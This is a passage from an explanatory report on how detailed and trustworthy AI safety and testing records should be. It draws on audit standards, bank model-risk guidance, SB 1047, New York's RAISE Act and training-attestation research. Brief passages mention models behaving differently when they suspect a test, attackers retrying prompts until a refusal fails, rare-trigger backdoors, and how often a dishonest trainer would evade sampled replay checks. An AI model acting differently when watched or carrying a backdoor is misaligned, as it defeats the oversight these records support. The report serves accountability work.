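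Reed and colleagues applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, since some of the 28 are alternatives to each other. Sixteen were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven even partly. These included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what result would overturn the conclusion.

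Individual tests scored lower than that combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for another test. The best result was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google's.

The Gemini report compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with people's. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. A reader of the original chart would have seen a modest improvement on the previous model and could easily have missed how well the new one did against experts.

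All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, and they say some judgements were unavoidably subjective, though they discussed disagreements and sent their findings to the companies. The three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores show what companies chose to publish without the standard. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, and other companies probably did worse.

### Larger checks in 2026

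Standards for test records were still taking shape in 2026. In a notice about its draft guidance on automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST said that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether they included a few basic settings needed to rerun each test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The outsiders had reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers had reported none. Nobody had filled in the field for a link to a preregistered plan.

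These gaps matter more because readers can rarely confirm a result against another tester's. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Without the settings, a reader often can't tell whether such a difference comes from the prompts, the marking or a mistake.

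The project's website, EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, covers a larger collection of results, of which a smaller share, 78%, are missing at least one setting. The difference could reflect better reporting or just a different mix of results. Both figures describe only what people published, and a developer may have every setting in its internal files. A complete set of fields is also little evidence that the test was good.

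Safety claims often lack information more basic than a setting. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what a reader would need to check common types of claim. To check that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, for example, a reader needs the prompts, the marking rules and the model version, but developers typically withhold the prompts. When developers claim that outside experts found the model gave no dangerous help above a threshold, they almost never publish the test procedure or the reason for the threshold.

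Some test evidence is dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose showing it to reviewers in confidence, or weakening the claim if that is impossible. Their proposal concerns papers at one research conference, but the principle would also suit design and development records. If a company can't let anyone outside the test team see the evidence, its release decision should not rest mainly on that evidence.

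### What a good test record leaves open

The calculation for the X-ray system covers patients like those in the sample. The final test used only fixed machines, so its 1.1% figure cannot be applied to portable ones, even if the team adds more images from the radiology department.

The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of cases in the sample. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 images show a very small collapse, and the model missed six of them and five of the other 950. Its miss rate is 12% for small collapses and about 0.5% for the rest. At a hospital where small collapses make up 15% of cases instead of 5%, the same model would miss about 2.2% and exceed the limit. The team should therefore record the result for each important group, with the number of images behind it. Six misses in 50 gives only a rough estimate, but it would be enough reason to look for more images of small collapses.

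Testing also can't establish very low failure rates with a reasonable number of trials. To show that a system fails at most once in a million uses, a team would need about three million trials without a failure.

People who use general-purpose models to cause harm may not resemble a random sample of users. An attacker can keep trying prompts until one works, so a model that refuses 99.9% of randomly chosen harmful requests may still comply after an afternoon of attempts. Models may also behave differently when the prompt suggests a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting any output that describes the interaction as a test or possible test, but adds that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

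A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do it under those conditions, but a model that fails may only have been given the wrong prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that testers cannot yet show that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability or tendency. Some developers have said that their own tests could not rule out dangerous biological, chemical or hacking abilities. After a negative result, a team should record what it tried and for how long, and should not conclude that the model cannot do the task.

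## When the detail is sufficient

A note of what testers tried, and for how long, could take up one line or three hundred pages. Laws and standards often require "sufficient" or "detailed" records, but a team can't tell from those words alone how much to write. It also has to know who will use the record and for what task. The X-ray team's one-line entry, "set cut-off to 0.3", is enough for a technician checking that the hospital's copy of the software uses the right cut-off, but it doesn't help a new manager who wants to know whether 0.4 would be safe.

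A record can be considered sufficient for a given reader and task if the reader can do the task correctly, in the time available, using only the record and the knowledge such a person normally has. Length is a poor guide to sufficiency, because extra pages help only if they contain an answer the reader needs. Anyone can test sufficiency by giving the record to a suitable reader and seeing whether they can do the task. Karsenty's study of mechanical designers, described earlier, did roughly this.

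A company could abuse the definition by choosing an undemanding reader, which is a good reason for a law or standard to specify the reader instead. Nobody can foresee every reader, and an accident investigator in 2031 may want a fact that nobody thought to record in 2026. No standard of detail can completely solve that problem, but a team can do fairly well by writing for a competent reader who was not involved in the work.

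### The uninvolved expert

Accountants have worked out this idea in the most detail. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American public companies. Its *AS 1215*, in the version effective 15 December 2026, requires auditors to document their work for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement". That reader must be able to understand what the auditors did, when and how thoroughly they did it, what they found and what they concluded. The reader must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when each was done.

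Applied to AI, this becomes the uninvolved-expert test, under which the detail is sufficient if a competent person who took no part in the work can understand what the team did, found and concluded. AS 1215 governs only auditors' own working papers, not the records of the companies they audit or of AI developers, so its use here is an analogy. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3* traces the underlying idea to a "reviewability" standard that the US General Accounting Office set for government audits.

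The PCAOB's imagined reader is an expert who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry. For the X-ray system, the equivalent might be an engineer who has built other medical imaging software and has read up on collapsed lungs. The team can assume this engineer knows what a false alarm is, but it must explain why it believes radiologists can promptly read 50 flagged images a day.

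The analogy with auditing is weakest on how much an expert reader already knows. Auditors share training and vocabulary, so they would probably agree on what an experienced colleague can follow. AI developers have fewer shared conventions, and someone who has spent ten years on image classifiers may struggle to follow a language model's training log. A careful team therefore states what background a reader needs to understand its record.

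AS 1215 gives five factors for deciding how much documentation a piece of work needs. They carry over to the X-ray system fairly well:

| Factor in AS 1215 | What it could mean for the X-ray team |
|---|---|
| Nature of the procedure | An automated test needs little prose if the team keeps the script. If a radiologist checks images by eye, the team must describe what the radiologist looked for. |
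| Risk of a material misstatement | A wrong cut-off could leave a patient waiting, so it needs more detail than the size of a button. |
| Extent of judgement | The estimate of 50 images a day needs more explanation than the count of misses. |
| Significance of the evidence | The whole choice rests on the results for 2,000 collapsed lungs, so they need the fullest description. |
| Conclusions that a reader could not readily work out | The figures show that a cut-off of 0.2 misses fewer collapsed lungs. The team has to write down why it still chose 0.3. |

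If an auditor learns after closing the file that somebody may have skipped a procedure, PCAOB rules require the auditor to show that the work was sufficient, using persuasive evidence other than the missing notes. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but is not enough by itself.

The X-ray team has a gap of this kind in T31, the test on unlisted types of machine, which has no result on file. An engineer who remembers running it in April and seeing it pass may well be right, but under the PCAOB's rule the gap remains until someone finds the server's log or runs T31 again. The rule is useful even while the team still works together, when it can seem pedantic. Later readers may have nobody to ask, and someone whose release depended on a pass is not a reliable source for whether the test passed.

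### What happened to the bank regulators' test

American bank regulators used to have a similar standard. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, covered models that banks use for tasks such as valuing investments and measuring risks. It called for documentation detailed enough for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions.

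SR 11-7 requires enough detail for a reader to understand the model, whereas PCAOB's standard requires enough to understand the work done. A clear description of the X-ray model, including its 2% limit and its lack of training on portable machines, could therefore satisfy SR 11-7 without revealing that the team considered a cut-off of 0.4.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Its two-sentence paragraph on documentation states that "adequate" documentation can help a bank keep operating, track recommendations and repair its models, but doesn't define "adequate" or specify a reader. The new guidance drops SR 11-7's standard of detail, although a separate passage on validation still mentions documenting key modelling choices and assumptions.

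SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. It still covers conventional AI models. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

The regulators wanted an approach tailored to each bank's size and risks, which they could have had without dropping the test. It is reasonable to require less documentation for a minor model, but a bank can write less and still write for someone unfamiliar with the model.

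### Repeating a test and checking a procedure

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, contains two other standards of detail. The bill covered the most powerful AI models. The legislature passed it in August 2024 and the governor vetoed it, but its wording is still worth studying.

SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties. They would also have had to record, as and when reasonably possible, their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure".

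The clause covers the procedure but doesn't define a successful repeat. Suppose an outsider repeats the X-ray team's final test, in which the model missed 11 of 1,000 collapsed lungs and the limit was 12. With the same images and software, the outsider should get 11 again, and any other number points to a mistake or a missing setting. With 1,000 new images, the model has about a 31% chance of missing more than 12, even if its true miss rate is exactly 1.1%. A good record therefore specifies which kind of repeat it supports and how much a new result could differ without casting doubt on the old one.

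Detail also differs from access, because an outsider who isn't allowed to see patients' images could not carry out the X-ray team's procedure even if the team described it perfectly. A record can pass the replication test without containing any reasons. Someone with the script, the images and the software can reproduce the 11 misses without learning why the limit is 2%.

Under SB 1047's adherence test, a developer's safety and security protocol, its written procedures for managing a model's risks, had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether people had followed them. "The team will retest the model regularly" fails this test because nobody can tell when the team has broken it. A sufficient version would be "Within five working days of every retraining, the team will test the model on 1,000 new images and will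 not release it if it misses more than 12," which an outsider with the dates and results could quickly check.

A useless rule can still pass the adherence test. For example, anyone can check whether a team held a safety meeting every month, even if the meetings achieve nothing. SB 1047 partly addressed this weakness by also requiring procedures that, if followed, would fulfil the developer's duty of reasonable care.

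### Neither test survives in New York

New York's RAISE Act originally contained both tests but lost them in stages. Bill 6953-A, a draft the New York State Senate printed in 2025, had clauses very close to California's. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), kept the replication test but not the adherence test. Its protocol only had to "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the Act, and people can comply with instructions too loose for anyone to check their compliance later.

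According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Hochul signed the original Act on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in force from 1 January 2027, replaces the earlier article with one that contains neither test.

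| Text | Replication test | Adherence test | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York's draft 6953-A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York's Act as signed in December 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| New York's Act as amended, in force from 2027 | No | No | No |

The adherence test and the outside audit were removed from the New York text together, which makes some sense because the auditor was the most obvious person to apply the test.

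Under the amended Act, large developers must publish a framework that "describes in detail" how they handle ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment and safety incidents. The Act does not specify who the detail is for or what that reader should be able to do with it. Developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but nobody could repeat a test from a summary.

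The missing adherence test may make the Act harder for the state to enforce. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act on 17 November 2026. If a framework promises "appropriate testing before significant releases", the unit will struggle to prove a breach. A developer that promises a named test, a date and a limit takes on more legal risk, because the unit can check whether it kept its promise.

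Some parts of the Act still favor detail. A court might find a vague framework insufficiently detailed, and the Act prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance. The state office that administers the Act can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could perhaps restore something like either test. The replication idea also remains in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires reproducible evaluations (see the previous section).

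### Enough to judge compliance

Under Article 11 of the EU's AI Act, technical documentation must give authorities and outside assessors the information they need to judge whether a high-risk system complies with the Act's requirements.

Annex IV gives the provider a known list to work through, and the authority reading the file has the power to reject it. But the record may omit anything the list doesn't require. Annex IV does not expressly require rejected options, so an X-ray file could satisfy an authority and still leave a new engineer unable to tell why the team didn't choose 0.4. An authority is also more interested in whether the system complies now than in whether someone could safely modify it in three years, although patients may be most at risk when it is modified.

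The compliance test can also require more than an uninvolved expert needs. An expert might need only a table of misses, while an authority needs the dated and signed test report that supports it.

### Detail in proportion to risk

Under Recital (c) of the EU Code of Practice, how much detail a company documents and reports should depend on how serious the systemic risks are. The PCAOB's factors and SR 26-2 rely on the same principle. The principle is hard to object to, because a team that documents everything in equal detail has less time for the entries that matter.

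However, proportionality only helps a team decide where to focus its effort. A writer still needs one of the other tests to know when an important entry is finished.

A team also has to judge a risk before it can decide how much to write about it. If it underestimates the risk, it will write too little, and the thin record will hide the mistake. The engineer who deleted the blurred X-rays, for instance, might have considered the deletion routine tidying, even if it removed many of the sickest patients from the training data.

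Requiring a minimum record for low-risk decisions would limit the damage when an engineer misjudges the risk. Even the shortest entry could include the engineer's reason for thinking the risk was low, such as "deleted 1,200 blurred images; looked at 50 and saw nothing unusual about the patients". A doctor who reads that one line can ask how the engineer could tell that the patients weren't unusual.

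### Does the decision maker understand the record?

All these tests concern what a reader could learn from the record, but none establishes whether the person who approved the system learned it. SB 1047 came closest, because it would have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance and describe the materials they had reviewed. A list of materials shows what the officer had available, but it is weak evidence that they understood it.

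In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision makers record what they do and do not understand. They argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. It is weaker evidence now, because companies work faster and AI can produce documents that look coherent even when no human understands the subject.

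Their proposal has two main documents. An Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It includes the safety argument, the evidence supporting it, and the simplifications that are false but "true enough". For the X-ray system, one such simplification is the assumption of 50 images a day for every radiologist and every shift.

The decision maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming that they understand enough to make this decision. The claim has four parts: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why they framed the decision as they did. Clara Weiss, the X-ray team's clinical safety lead, might understand everything about 0.3 and 0.4 and still be answering the wrong question if the hospital's real problem is that no radiologist is on duty at night.

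For each part, the decision maker has to show that they can follow the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and say how it would need to be revised. Nobody can master every detail, so Barrett and colleagues allow "warranted deference", in which the decision maker relies on someone else's understanding and gives reasons for trusting it.

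The most practical part is a register of things the decision maker does not understand. Each entry needs two separate judgements, whether the person grasps the item and whether the decision depends on it. Weiss's register might contain these:

| Item | Does Weiss grasp it? | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model turns an image into a score | Its role only | No, only on the measured misses | Records the gap and goes on |
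| How the two radiologists arrived at 50 images a day | Partly | Yes | Has someone measure it, explains why she trusts the estimate, or withholds approval |

The judgement about what the decision depends on is probably the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the model has learned to recognise the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. It would do well on images of patients already under treatment and badly on images of untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Weiss's decision would then have depended on how the model works after all. Her register would not have caught the error, but an investigator could use it to find exactly where her reasoning went wrong.

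Barrett and colleagues also suggest ways to test understanding, such as having decision makers defend the safety argument without help from AI, or giving them a plausible but flawed AI output to criticise. They tried their method on two cases, a fictional robot company's plan to use an AI coding agent and a published argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In both, they were able to write the documents and devise the tests, and they found that doing so changed the safety argument and even the decision. But they have not yet given the tests to decision makers, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from well-rehearsed answers.

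### The X-ray entry under each test

The table applies the tests to the team's one-line entry and to its complete entry for the cut-off score.

| Test | One-line entry | Complete entry |
|---|---|---|
| Uninvolved expert: can a competent stranger understand what the team did, found and concluded? | Fails | Nearly passes. It omits who ran the tests, who checked them, and when. |
| Replication: can a third party repeat the testing procedure? | Fails | Fails. It gives no software version, list of images or rule for counting crashes. |
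| Adherence: can a third party readily tell whether people followed it? | Passes | Passes for the cut-off, fails for one of the conditions for reopening the decision |
| Compliance: can an authority judge whether the system meets the law? | Fails | Passes only as part of a file with signed test reports |
| Understanding: did the person who decided grasp what the decision depends on? | No evidence | Hardly any evidence |

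The one-line entry passes the adherence test because anyone can check the software to see whether the cut-off is 0.3. The complete entry does worse on that test because it commits the team to more. It requires them to reopen the decision if the software "flags more than 50 images a day for a week". If the daily counts are 61, 48, 55, 52, 49, 58 and 62, the average is 55 but two of the days are under 50, so one reader would reopen the decision and another would not. Changing the condition to "more than 350 images in any seven consecutive days" would remove the ambiguity.

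An outsider can't repeat the measurements from the entry alone, but anyone who applies its criteria to the team's figures will choose 0.3, as the team did.

To specify the measurements exactly, the team needs to identify its images. Under AS 1215, auditors who pick a sample of cheques must record something that identifies each one, such as its number. If they take every fortieth invoice, they can record the source, the starting point and the interval. The X-ray team likewise needs to list the numbers of its 2,000 images, unless a simple rule would let a stranger pick out the same ones.

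A record that passes a demanding test does not necessarily pass the easier ones. An expert can learn almost nothing from a bare test script about why anyone ran it, even if the script passes the replication test, while a well-argued memo can satisfy the expert without letting anyone repeat the test. For a decision that affects a hazard, the uninvolved-expert test is the best default, because successors, auditors and investigators all need to understand the reasoning from the record. Any result that supports the decision should also pass the replication test, and any rule that people have to follow later should pass the adherence test.

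### A study that nobody can repeat

Before release, the X-ray team might spend six months at the hospital measuring how quickly radiologists reach patients with collapsed lungs, first without the software and then with it. Nobody can repeat this study exactly, because the radiologists have now used the software and the hospital has no reason to pay for another six months. Some large training runs are also too expensive to repeat. However, the replication clauses in SB 1047 and the signed RAISE Act covered only tests, so they would not have required enough detail to train the model again.

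The replication test still applies here because it checks whether the procedure is described clearly enough to repeat, even if nobody has the resources to repeat it. To check this on paper, an engineer from another team can read the procedure, write down every step they would take, and list each question they would have to ask. If the list includes a question like "Does the clock start at the scan or when the image reaches the queue?", the description isn't finished.

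The team should also keep the raw data, in this case the time of every scan and every reading, so that an outsider can redo the analysis even though they can't redo the study. It should also record circumstances that a repeat would have averaged out, such as a flu outbreak in the fourth month. When a study can't be repeated, readers rely more on the uninvolved expert's judgement of whether it was good, so an expensive study needs a fuller account than a cheap one.

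### A test too dangerous to describe

Suppose a security tester discovers that a small change to an image file makes the X-ray model miss obvious collapses. A full description would help the team fix the problem, but an attacker could also use it to hide patients from the radiologists. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in tests of whether a language model could help someone make a weapon.

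Different readers need different details, so the team can keep the exact steps in a restricted file for the few people who have to repeat the test or repair the fault. The general record would give the type of weakness, the number of attempts and successes, the effect on the release decision, and the name of someone who can open the restricted file. A manager can decide from this record whether to delay the release.

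Several of the legal texts use such layers. SB 1047 would have let developers redact their published protocols, but only as reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. The attorney general could have asked for the full version, and auditors would have had access to unredacted material as needed. New York's amended Act requires developers to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and to keep the redacted text for five years. Unlike the version signed in 2025, it has no clause letting the attorney general see the full text on request, though investigators may have other powers to demand it.

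However detailed it is, a secret file with no independent reader is sufficient for nobody outside the team.

### A record too long to read

A complete record can fail because it is too long. If the X-ray team's file has 6,000 pages and a reviewer needs two minutes a page, reading it takes 200 hours, or five working weeks. A reviewer with two days will read about 8% of it. Each page might satisfy an uninvolved expert, but the whole file would not, because the expert could not find the few pages that matter.

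The PCAOB requires auditors to address this with an "engagement completion document" that identifies every significant finding or issue. The document can contain the necessary information or point to it elsewhere, but it and the records it cites must together be specific enough for a reviewer to understand those issues thoroughly. The X-ray team's version could be four pages long, with a paragraph on each serious hazard that covers its safeguard, the test result, any remaining doubts and links to the supporting records.

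Whoever writes the summary also decides what is significant, so T31's missing result could be left out of a four-page summary without anybody lying. A reviewer can guard against this by reading a few detailed entries that the summary omits and asking whether it should have included them. An explicit rule also helps, such as requiring the summary to list every hazard whose test is missing, failed or out of date.

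AI tools can search and summarise a long file, which makes the volume easier to handle. But the problem Barrett and colleagues describe remains, because a manager who has read only a fluent summary may be unable to say what would happen if one of its assumptions failed.

### How finely to specify a model's principles

The X-ray software performs one task, so its makers can state its requirements as numbers. A general-purpose model gets requests that nobody anticipated, so its developer describes the intended behaviour partly through principles. The EU Code requires signatories to report these principles and their order of priority when they conflict, but does not set how detailed the principles must be.

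The principle "help the user unless this could lead to serious harm" fails the adherence test when a user asks how to open a locked medicine cabinet. One reader thinks the model should help, since people lose keys, while another thinks it should refuse, because the user may be after someone else's drugs. The principle is too vague for either reader to show that the model had broken it.

The developer could add a rule that the model must never explain how to open medicine cabinets. Anyone could check whether the model follows it, but the rule would stop the model from helping a carer whose patient urgently needs an inhaler. Each more specific rule makes behaviour easier to check but produces some bad answers that a sensible person would have avoided. No list of rules could cover every request.

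Reasons and worked examples can add precision with fewer drawbacks. If the developer writes that the model should weigh how urgent the need is, how dangerous the contents could be, and how easily the user could get help elsewhere, a reader can apply these factors to requests to open a gun safe or a locked car. The order of priority needs the most care because it determines the outcome of the hardest cases.

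To measure whether its principles are detailed enough, a developer could give two people who didn't help write them the same 40 borderline conversations and ask each whether the model's answer conforms. If each person judged about half the answers to conform, they would agree on about 20 by chance. Agreement on 36 would suggest that the principles settle most such cases. Agreement on 23 would mean that they settle very few, and the developer should then either refine them or record that it is deliberately leaving these cases to the model's judgement, and why. High agreement is most important where a wrong answer could cause serious harm, but it doesn't show that the principles are good, since two people can agree on how to apply a bad rule.

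### Judging one entry

A team can combine these tests into a check that takes about an hour per entry. No study has tried this combination, so teams should treat it as a starting point.

1. Name the reader, the task and the time available. For a decision that affects a hazard, start with an uninvolved expert who has 30 minutes.
2. Before reopening the entry, write six to ten questions that this reader must be able to answer. Include one about a rejected option, one about the weakest evidence, and one about what would reverse the decision.
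3. Give the entry and the documents it links to, but no oral explanation, to someone who fits the description.
4. Have the reader write down each answer and the passage that supports it, and mark any guesses.
5. If the entry relies on a test, have the reader list the steps for repeating it. If it contains a rule, give the reader two borderline cases and ask whether anyone broke the rule.
6. Compare the answers with what the authors know. A confident wrong answer is worse than a blank, because a later reader would act on it.
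7. For each gap, ask whether the missing information could change the decision. If it could, find written evidence or do the work again. If it couldn't, add the information where this is easy, and otherwise note the gap and move on.
8. Have someone other than the author review the gaps that the team decided to leave.

Suppose the X-ray team gives its complete cut-off entry to Nadia Petrov, an engineer on another product. She correctly explains why the team rejected 0.4 and 0.2, but she can't tell who ran the tests or which version they used, and she asks whether "for a week" refers to an average. She read in the entry that two radiologists estimated the limit of 50 images a day, so she also writes that two are always on duty, although only one works at night.

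The tester's name would not change the choice of 0.3, but adding it takes a minute. The software version and the list of images take a little longer to add, but the team needs them because the choice is based on that test. The team also rewrites the condition about the week. The night shift is a more serious gap because one radiologist may not keep up with the flagged images that arrive overnight. Rewriting the record can't fix this, since nobody has measured how quickly the night radiologist opens those images. The team records the time taken for each flagged image over the next two weeks, and Weiss reviews the cut-off again when she has the figures.

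## When a record can be believed

An entry can answer every question an outside engineer has and still be false. Clara Weiss, the X-ray team's clinical safety lead, could write a thorough account of the cut-off decision in June, after an accident, and date it 12 March, and nobody could tell from the text alone. Whether a record deserves belief depends largely on when people write the entries, whether they include evidence against their own conclusion, who can alter the file, and how long it survives. AI agents now write much of the code and some of the documents, so it also matters where the stated reasons came from.

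### Entries written at the time

According to Recital (j) of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, information about events that could lead to a serious incident is often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company hears about the incident. Signatories therefore accept that they can't wait until then to start documenting. In the X-ray software, for instance, each update might overwrite the list of approved machine types. If a missed image comes to light three weeks later, nobody can say what the list contained when the image was missed unless the team kept a dated copy.

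The AI Act does little to stop firms from writing their records late. Its only deadline for the first version of the file is the day the system goes on the market, so a firm could write down two years of design reasons in the final two weeks. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes a question for development teams about how often they review and update the file, which would help to expose late records.

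American auditors follow a stricter rule, the PCAOB's documentation standard AS 1215. They must complete their procedures, gather sufficient evidence and finish reviewing the file before they release a report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file. After that, they may not delete anything. They may still add documents, but they must record the date of each addition, who prepared it and why they added it.

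Suppose the X-ray team releases its software on 20 April 2026 and closes the file on 4 May. A later addition might read:

> On 9 June 2026, Priya Nair added the numbers of the 1,000 images in the final test. They were left out by mistake in April and were recovered from the test server.

A reader can see that the list arrived seven weeks after release and can ask to look at the server. If Nair had quietly filed it with the April documents, anyone who found out would have reason to doubt the rest of the file. Unlike an audit, which ends, a trained model keeps changing, so the team would need to close one file for each release and open another for the next.

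Two other parts of the Code produce evidence that is hard to fake afterwards. Signatories must test a model at set points during its development, such as after a certain amount of training, which leaves dated results from before anyone knew how the finished model would perform. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached, and state their assumptions. Readers can later compare the forecast with what happened.

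### Evidence against the conclusion

A team can write every entry on the day and still leave out evidence against its conclusions. AS 1215 requires auditors to keep any information they have identified on a significant issue that contradicts their final conclusion, and to record what they did about it. They must also document disagreements over the final conclusions and the basis for settling them. A team member who still disagrees should document the disagreement personally. This is a good rule, because colleagues who reject that person's view are rarely the best people to summarise it.

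The X-ray team's release decision could take up one line:

> 20 April 2026: final test passed, 11 misses against a limit of 12. Approved. C. Weiss.

Every word of it is true. If the team followed the auditors' rules, the entry would also contain something like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contrary evidence | The model missed 6 of the 50 very small lung collapses in the test (12%). |
| Response | Two radiologists judged that most of these patients could safely wait a few hours. The team will test 200 more such images by July. |
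| Disagreement, in Tom Hale's words | "I would not release this yet. The limit of 50 flagged images a day came from colleagues on the day shift, and at night there is only one of us." |
| How Weiss settled it | Release for the day shift only, until someone has measured how quickly the night radiologist opens flagged images. |

A hospital manager who saw only the one-line version might well switch the software on at night. After an accident, the longer entry would show that the team knew about the small collapses and had decided to accept the risk.

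The auditors' rule covers only information they have identified. If the X-ray team never counts small collapses separately, it has no awkward result to keep. A test plan that names the patient groups in advance makes it harder for the team to avoid measuring results for each one.

People also hold back doubts because a court might read them. Under Recital (j), reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the recital doesn't cover internal objections, and a voluntary code can't bind a court. The Code does require a signatory to assess, at least once a year after releasing a model, whether it has followed its own risk framework, and to include any instances where it did not and the reasons for them.

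### Protecting entries from later changes

Programmers use version control software to keep every saved version of a file and show colleagues who changed what, but someone with enough access can rewrite the history. A hash chain makes rewriting easier to detect. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, a changed file gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given code.

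*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses a chain of this kind as a ledger for training runs. Each new code depends on the new entry and on the code before it:

hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁ || entryₜ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the two bars mean the program joins the previous code to the new entry before hashing them. Three entries from the X-ray record could form the chain below. The codes are invented and shortened from the usual 64 characters.

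| | Entry | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 March: cut-off set to 0.3 | – | 7f2a |
| 2 | 1 April: the final test allows at most 12 misses | 7f2a | c91e |
| 3 | 9 April: final test, 11 misses | c91e | 04bd |

Suppose a recount in June finds 14 misses, and somebody changes the limit in entry 2 from 12 to 15 so that the release still looks sound. The program now calculates e530 for entry 2, but entry 3 still contains c91e, so the chain is broken.

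A more careful forger would also recalculate the codes for entries 2 and 3. The chain would then be consistent again, but it would end in a different code, say 88f6. To catch this, a reader needs a copy of 04bd that the forger can't alter. The team could email each new code to the hospital without sharing the entries. Digital signatures also help, because a forger would need the secret key of the person who signed the entry, but they don't stop Weiss from changing her own entry and signing it again.

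An intact chain is not evidence that its entries are true or complete. If Weiss had written "radiologists can read 50 images a day" without asking any radiologists, the program would still have given the entry a valid code. If the team had run the final test four times and entered only the best run, the chain would look the same. The chain doesn't verify dates either, because they are only text. The hospital's copy of 04bd proves that entry 3 existed by the day the email arrived, but the team could have written all three entries that morning.

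The checks in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* do not independently verify that the training was done correctly. To find entries missing from a record, a reader needs a source outside the team's control, such as the bill from the company that rents computers to the team. If the bill lists 40 test jobs and the record explains 36, the other four still need an explanation.

### Records made during training

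People mistype settings and forget runs, so researchers are developing ways to generate records directly from training. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), an engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings to a platform, which trains the model and produces a signed inventory of the job. Someone who holds a copy of the dataset can later upload it and check whether its hash matches the one in the inventory. The platform supports image classification, so it could in principle train an X-ray model.

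In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that before a company uses a model, software should check signed claims about its data, code, settings and training run, then allow, quarantine or block it. They describe how they would test the idea but have no results yet. They also concede that such checks can't rule out a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the model receives a rare trigger.

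A record is harder to check when the trainer is dishonest. A checker can reproduce short stretches of training, apart from tiny rounding differences, by starting from the same saved checkpoint and using the same data in the same order. Retraining the whole model and comparing the results wouldn't work, because even two honest runs never end with exactly the same weights.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update to a model in a signed chain and replays a random sample of the updates, 1% in the main tests. If replay were the only safeguard, a trainer who altered ten updates would escape detection about 90% of the time, and one who altered 299 would escape just under 5% of the time. The system also takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at each step, which makes it hard to swap the weights between updates. In tests, it caught nearly all attempts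 to add, remove or replace training data on a scale large enough to corrupt a model.

Liu and Sharma tested their system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and at the largest size training took at most 19% longer. That slowdown seems acceptable, though the leading models are far larger. A more serious worry is that the practical version assumes the trainer can't tamper with a disguised program that signs the entries. This is a strong assumption, because the trainer controls the machine the program runs on.

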